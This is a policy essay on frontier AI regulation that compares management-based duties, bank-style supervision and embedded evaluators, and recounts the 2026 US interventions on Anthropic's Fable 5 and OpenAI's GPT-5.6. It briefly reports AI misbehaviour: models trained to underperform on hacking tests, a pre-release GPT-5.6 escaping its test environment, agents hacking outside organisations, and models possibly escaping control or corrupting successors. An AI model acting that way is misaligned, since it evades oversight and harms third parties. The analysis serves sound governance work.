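Regulators can apply a broad duty by making each company plan how to meet it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article of that name. A government can tell a food factory which equipment to use, set a limit on bacteria in the finished food, or require the factory to study its own production and write a plan for controlling the dangers. A factory writing such a plan might identify undercooked meat as a hazard, set a cooking temperature, record the temperature of every batch, and decide in advance what to do with any batch that falls short. Inspectors then check the plan and the records.

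Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach most useful where companies differ too much for one set of instructions and where the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI fits the second condition very well, because nobody can estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe from accident records. A safety framework is the lab's equivalent of the factory's plan, but it is harder to check. An inspector can recognise a bad food safety plan because food scientists know what temperature kills salmonella, but there is no such number for the risk that a model might help someone break into a power station.

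### Broad duties in current law

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models by methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Terms like "state of the art" and "adequate" let the duties become stricter as methods improve, without an amendment to the Act.

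The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. A lab that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and why, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model before release. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that declines must show in some other way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

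California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside assessors, but the developer decides what those practices are. New York's amended RAISE Act follows much the same model. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

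| Law | Largest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

There is little enforcement to study yet, because the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months and New York's law has not taken effect.

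The EU could fine a lab with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is far smaller, less than two and a half hours' income from the new model in the earlier example, which earns $10 million a day. A lab might still obey California's law to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but the fine alone gives it little reason to.

Larger fines may matter less than a better chance of detection. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing-home industry and compared their answers with official compliance records. Executives' belief that inspectors would detect violations partly predicted compliance, but the punishment they expected, in likelihood or severity, did not. The regulator had only a narrow range of sanctions, so this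 is weak evidence about what a $600 million fine would do, but it supports the view that broad duties need people who regularly check compliance.

### Who decides what is adequate

The main objection to these laws is that developers end up writing their own standard. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that the three leading labs have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Its claim about the law seems right for the state laws but is too sweeping for the EU, where developers must reduce systemic risks and the Commission can judge whether they have done so.

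A law that punishes labs for breaking their promises, but not for making weak ones, can favor labs that promise less. Suppose one lab promises to withhold any model that gives criminals "significant" help with hacking, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The second lab can release almost anything, including models that could put the first lab in breach of the law. California also lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so even the first lab could drop an inconvenient promise, though its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less from the start.

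On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", would set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each lab still write a framework, but that the government decide the minimum it must contain. In ARI's words, "input is different from authorship". Government examiners would check whether a lab followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. The government could eventually delegate some of the compliance checks to private firms, but it would always have to judge the quality of the frameworks itself.

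Supporters of broad standards can accept much of this. Schuett and colleagues want the government to require labs to keep risk acceptable, and want officials to correct labs that interpret this duty too leniently. The objection therefore applies to laws that only require publication, and much less to a broad duty that a competent regulator enforces. The remaining dispute is whether officials can yet write useful minimum requirements. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise to specify how labs should link safeguards to dangerous abilities. A regulator can now compare the frameworks that a dozen companies have published and copy the best parts. It could probably write a respectable minimum for security or incident response, but would have more trouble setting a limit on how much help a model may give with hacking.

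ARI would let the regulator raise the minimum when a lab demonstrates stronger safeguards, but never lower it. A lab with a cheap new safeguard might publicise it, since its rivals would have to catch up, but a lab with an expensive one might keep quiet to avoid making a voluntary cost permanent.

Harsh enforcement of a vague duty can also discourage companies from experimenting, which such a duty is supposed to encourage. Schwarcz (2009), in *The 'Principles' Paradox*, argues that a company facing unpredictable liability will choose the most cautious reading of a principle and treat that reading as a rule. A lab might run the same tests as its competitors because no court has yet found those tests careless, even if its own researchers have found something better. Schwarcz proposes protecting companies that exercise judgement in good faith. ARI rejects any such safe harbour for labs that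 comply with its scheme, so a lab could still be sued if it tried a promising new safeguard that failed.

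## The case for judging each release separately

A lab that tries an unproven safeguard under a broad duty has to guess how a court would judge the safeguard after a failure. If officials decide on each release beforehand, the lab can show them the safeguard and get an answer while there is still time to change it. Supporters of case-by-case discretion also think it handles dangers that nobody has described yet better than any legal text can.

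Those dangers can differ greatly from one model to the next. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical lab with two models, a very capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass a test on its own, yet the two together could be dangerous. A legislature could write a rule about this combination now that someone has thought of it, but the next lab's problem will probably be different. An official who has spent a month examining that lab's systems has some chance of noticing it.

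An official with good access could also reward safety work that doesn't show up in a test score. Under a fixed limit on hacking scores, a model that has really become safer gets the same result as one that its lab has only trained to score low on the test. An official who read the training records could approve the first model and hold back the second, so the honest lab would benefit from its extra work. This only works if the official can understand training records and has no reason to favour either lab.

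Emergencies are another reason to give officials some freedom. Suppose users discover, a week after release, that a model can disable hospital computer systems. An official with the power to suspend models could act that afternoon, whereas an agency that first had to amend its hacking test would usually need months. This is a good argument for an emergency power but a weaker one for letting officials decide every release, because a law could set the ordinary requirements in advance and still let officials suspend a model briefly in an emergency.

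### How bank supervision works

The usual model for this kind of oversight is banking. American banks must follow fixed rules, such as minimum levels of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses). But regulators also employ supervisors who judge how well each bank is run, some of whom work in the banks' offices.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studies bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For many years, supervisors typically examined a bank once a year and checked the quality of its loans on that date. Since the early 1990s, they have paid more attention to how a bank measures and controls its risks. They meet managers often, read internal reports, compare the bank with others they know, and change their expectations as banks invent new products.

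Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most). As Hirtle and colleagues explain, a supervisor who finds a problem most often issues a "matter requiring attention", which describes the problem and usually sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank writes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and check progress. The public normally hears nothing about this. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can issue a public order, impose a fine, or limit the bank's growth, dividends and mergers.

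An official might similarly write to an AI lab to say that its monitoring misses a third of its internal model use and that it has 60 days to fix this. No law would have to specify what share of internal use a lab must monitor. The lab would also face pressure well before anyone considered blocking a release. An official who can only approve or refuse a model may approve a doubtful one because refusal seems too drastic.

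### Evidence that supervisors reduce risk

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. Hirtle and colleagues got round this by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 while banks have grown very unevenly. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore rank near the top by size in St Louis but much lower in New York.

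Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 confirmed that rank matters, with the top five or so banks in each district receiving more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, finances and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. In the 2019 version of the paper, the top-ranked banks' share of non-performing loans (those on which borrowers have fallen behind) was 15% to 25% lower. Their earnings were also steadier, and the difference in risk was largest in downturns. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

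Because this isn't an experiment, the top banks in a district may differ from their matches in ways that are hard to measure, such as how much local competition they face. Hirtle and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They also don't know what the supervisors did that helped. They suggest, among other explanations, that supervision gives a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who want quick profits. Something similar could happen at a lab where the safety team wants another month of testing. But the comparison excluded the very largest banks because they had no suitable matches, and those banks are the most like a frontier lab in their importance to the whole industry.

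An office move in 1983 provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", were lenders that mostly financed home-buying. The regional office that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Nearly all who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field agents were left to supervise almost 500 thrifts. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally had no more than three. Kandrac and Schlusche studied what the thrifts did next in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021).

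The rules had not changed, and the move had nothing to do with the health of the local thrifts. The official reason was better transport links, and Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s. Even so, federally chartered thrifts in the district took much more risk than similar ones elsewhere. In the 2018 draft of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the move raised risky property investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. By the mid-1980s an average thrift had a net worth of about 3.5% of its assets, so if it had put an extra 7% of its assets into risky property, losing half of that investment would have wiped out its net worth. The affected thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more than those in other districts.

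At the same time, the thrifts started to look safer on paper. Their reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts, because they made more use of accounting devices such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about one point. The capital rule was still in force, but thrifts could satisfy it with bookkeeping because there were few supervisors to question the accounts. A lab could satisfy a safety rule in much the same way by training its model to fail a hacking test.

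In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the build-up of extra risk stopped when they arrived. The inspectors found many thrifts in a poor state, and the authorities sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. By a rough calculation, the lack of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

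Part of the damage came from delays in closing thrifts. Thrifts that failed in the district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier. The regulator knew the minimum but lacked the staff to find the thrifts that fell short and close them.

Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri. Neither state had much oil, so the fall in oil prices that hurt much of the region in the mid-1980s is unlikely to explain the results. Commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and showed no comparable increase in risk.

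The study compares normal supervision with almost none, in a period just after Congress had let thrifts into unfamiliar and risky markets. It therefore doesn't show how much a tenth examiner would add at a lab that already had nine. It also can't fully separate the effect of judgement from that of routine checking. The people who resigned were the ones allowed to use judgement, while most of the examiners who checked the accounts for technical violations stayed. But the move also disrupted the work of those who stayed, and examinations fell by 28%.

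Supervisors' distance from a bank seems to matter even when they keep their jobs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) summarises research on banks whose nearest supervisory office closed. The banks took on more debt relative to their capital, and the effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. The researchers' explanation is that nearby supervisors pick up information that is hard to put in a financial statement.

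### Choosing where to look

Inspectors with discretion can also decide whom to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the value of this discretion with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. According to J-PAL's summary of the project, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers took 960 highly polluting plants and randomly chose 481 for extra inspections, so the regulator did not decide which plants got the added visits. The extra inspections brought each of these plants up to about three a year. The other 479 plants carried on as before.

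Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues thought the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants, since they turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When the regulator was left to choose, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest.

Duflo and colleagues then used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model being right, because the experiment did not compare equal numbers of chosen and random inspections. The regulator achieved this with poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

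A regulator with five labs to watch can visit all of them, so it would choose where to look inside each one. An examiner who hears that a lab's security team has lost half its staff could spend the next month looking into security there instead of re-running a standard test. The evidence from Gujarat gives some reason to think this freedom is valuable, but inspectors there were checking plants against fixed pollution limits and did not have to decide how much pollution was too much.

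Bank supervisors also had fixed rules behind them, and none of the officials in these studies decided whether a company could launch a product. The evidence is therefore fairly good for letting inspectors demand corrections and choose what to examine, but much weaker for letting an official block a release.

### Overseeing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI law to focus on the large companies at the frontier rather than on individual models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. They compare banks with drug makers. The law can deal with drugs one at a time because a maker's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous. Bank regulation focuses more on the bank itself, since a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

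They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and the lab keeps changing it. Other dangers have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a lab's training methods, for example, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems.

Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a badly behaved model could try to escape control or corrupt its successor while the company is still using it internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, adds that the risk often depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere staff use it.

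These arguments are hard to reconcile with approving each release separately. If much of the danger arises during development, an official who waits for a lab to announce a model starts too late. Labs also constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law about releases has to define which changes count as a new release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that labs could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found. Between these reports, a lab would also report any decision that seemed likely to increase risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

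Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. It would include a well-funded lab with no product, which California's revenue test leaves out. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but regulators have dealt with this in banking and labour law, and it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they would still want special oversight of the largest developers.

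Entity-based regulation does not have to involve much discretion, because a law could apply to whole companies and still consist entirely of precise rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the duties should be, and their examples range from publishing basic safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Discretion is needed when someone has to judge whether a lab's procedures are good enough, and that person needs to see the procedures.

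### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have begun to let outsiders do some of this work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their risk assessments, but it can require redactions.

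METR had worked under much tighter terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but it removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which gave the first results of a high-access assessment, came out on 5 November. The evaluators had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Supporters of discretion hope for this kind of judgement, in which the evaluator checks whether a report's conclusion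 is right rather than only whether the developer has written a report.

However, outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to say when a finding depended heavily on redacted material.

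OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Each has an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail about two of the agreements, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

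| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| What it examines | AI risks generally, with access close to an employee's | Whether models try to undermine human control in training, testing or internal use | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
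| What it can publish | Risk assessments, and whether redactions affected them | Reports, and the conditions and limits of its work | Independent findings for the company and the public |
| What the lab can do | Redact non-public information | Redact confidential information and request delays | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

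### Where the comparison with banks fails

Evaluators such as METR have less power than bank supervisors. A supervisor can order a bank to fix a problem, and usually does so in secret. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but can't make the company act on it. Publicity may still put some pressure on a lab, especially one that cares about its reputation for safety.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could be a meaningful check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and that it is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Anthropic announced the terms a month after Gyges wrote this, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism,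 but an evaluator whose access depends on the lab's goodwill still has a reason to be tactful. Government examiners would not need the lab's permission, although bank examiners can also become too sympathetic to the banks they oversee.

A government could give AI examiners the power they lack by passing a law, but giving them something to measure would be harder. A bank examiner who suspects trouble can estimate how much the bank would lose if a tenth of its property loans failed, and compare that loss with its capital. Decades of failures show which kinds of loan are dangerous. Kandrac and Schlusche, for instance, could check that the investments they counted as risky had made thrifts elsewhere more likely to fail.

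An AI examiner has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio and almost no record of catastrophes. Even measuring what a model can do is difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. The evaluators who had far better access to Anthropic in October reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

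Without agreed measures, it is harder for a lab to show that an examiner wrongly held back its model, or for the public to find out that an examiner wrongly approved one. Mistakes could also do more harm than in banking. If a bank supervisor misses a bad loan, the bank's capital absorbs the loss, and deposit insurance protects most customers if the bank fails. A lab has no equivalent reserve to absorb the harm from a dangerous model.

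Examiners could gradually build up some of the missing record by comparing labs, as bank supervisors do when they pass on good practice from one bank to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made a start by assessing the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. Repeating that assessment every year with the same questions would at least show which labs were fixing the weaknesses that examiners had found.

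## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, federal officials strongly influenced when the public could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though no American law gives federal examiners the right to inspect AI labs the way they inspect banks.

The government's controls on model releases began with a voluntary programme. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before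 releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials and the developer would choose together.

Under one clause, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute anyway. But the clause doesn't forbid licensing under other laws, and a later part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

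### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers including the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the US government had also approved the release.

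Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping with hacking. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable offline within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

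At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody.

The letter mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but it gave Anthropic no specifics. Sacks said the weakness made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic replied that the weakness had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. In late July, Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026)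 that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked the claims against Fable.

### A licence requirement for one company

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can tell a single company in a private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. This is known as an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

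BIS can also send these letters without some of the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there was no interagency review before the Anthropic letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

The main legal dispute is whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An engineer who gives a foreign colleague a copy of a model's weights is probably making a deemed export. But a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

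Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling access to Fable a release is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government might reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make an answer from Fable a controlled release.

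Rozenshtein also considered a narrower argument for the government. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build such a tool might count as controlled technology. That would support a ban on particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible overall but doubted that it extended to remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote use under export controls, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

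The letter also covered foreigners from every country, while the regulation it cited concerns only military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether Commerce had followed the statute's public notice process, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

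Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, long before a final ruling was likely. A lab could lose far more by waiting for a court to judge a suspension than by agreeing to what officials want.

### What Anthropic changed

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, which quotes his letter, reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Mythos remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic continued to work with the government on adding more.

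According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other labs could learn very little from this about what their own safeguards had to achieve.

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable then passes those requests to a less capable model.

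It is unclear how much the classifier reduced the risk. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker could have used one of those models instead, and the classifier would have reassured officials and inconvenienced programmers without making anyone much safer. But Fox Business reported that the weakness gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If that was true, the classifier may have prevented serious attacks.

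The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown would be harder to justify, but Anthropic had an interest in presenting the results this way.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of existing cooperation. Keeping them would help CAISI test models properly, so they may do more for safety than the classifier did.

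Anthropic began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still require, and how easily someone could discover the technique. A government could then announce in advance what score would lead it to suspend a model. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the weakness in Fable would have scored low because weaker models could do the same thing.

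### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict an AI model before launch.

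OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

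OpenAI received a request rather than an order. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It also objects to making such a process permanent, because this would keep the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to take the request seriously.

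CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

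| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Just before release |
| Method | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Request |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time without general access | 18 days | 13 days |
| Known changes | New classifier and promises of closer cooperation | "Many changes", which OpenAI did not describe |

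In an interview on the day GPT-5.6 was released, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the US government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick. Without knowing what OpenAI changed, outsiders can't judge whether the talks made GPT-5.6 safer or only made officials more comfortable with it.

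Limits on customers also do not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported on 24 July that a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 had escaped from its test environment, and that an OpenAI agent had hacked a start-up during testing.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary framework passed on 1 August. Three days later the White House showed a draft to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not plan to publish the text, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions*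 (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

Most of the available details come from people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. The benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so a lab can't run the test itself to see whether its next model will be covered. It can ask the government to decide, but it must then wait for an official's answer.

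The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it exempts the releases that are hardest to undo.

During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. This would seriously inconvenience a lab whose staff rely on new models to write code. These are the only reported rules in the framework that deal with internal use, and they would apply for only a month, after the lab has finished most of its work.

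Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. That makes the test results more relevant to what the public will get. But a lab that learns of a deep flaw just before launch has a strong reason to patch it quickly rather than retrain the model. An earlier review would give the lab more time, although officials might then have to test the model again.

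Officials from several offices would take part in the review. This could help if one office knows more about hacking and another about biology, but a lab may not know whose objection alone could delay its model.

### The September accord and its deadlines

In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a broader accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

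| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls should stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In June, officials worried mostly about what foreign users might do with a model. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had hacked into other organisations, and the accord deals more directly with that danger.

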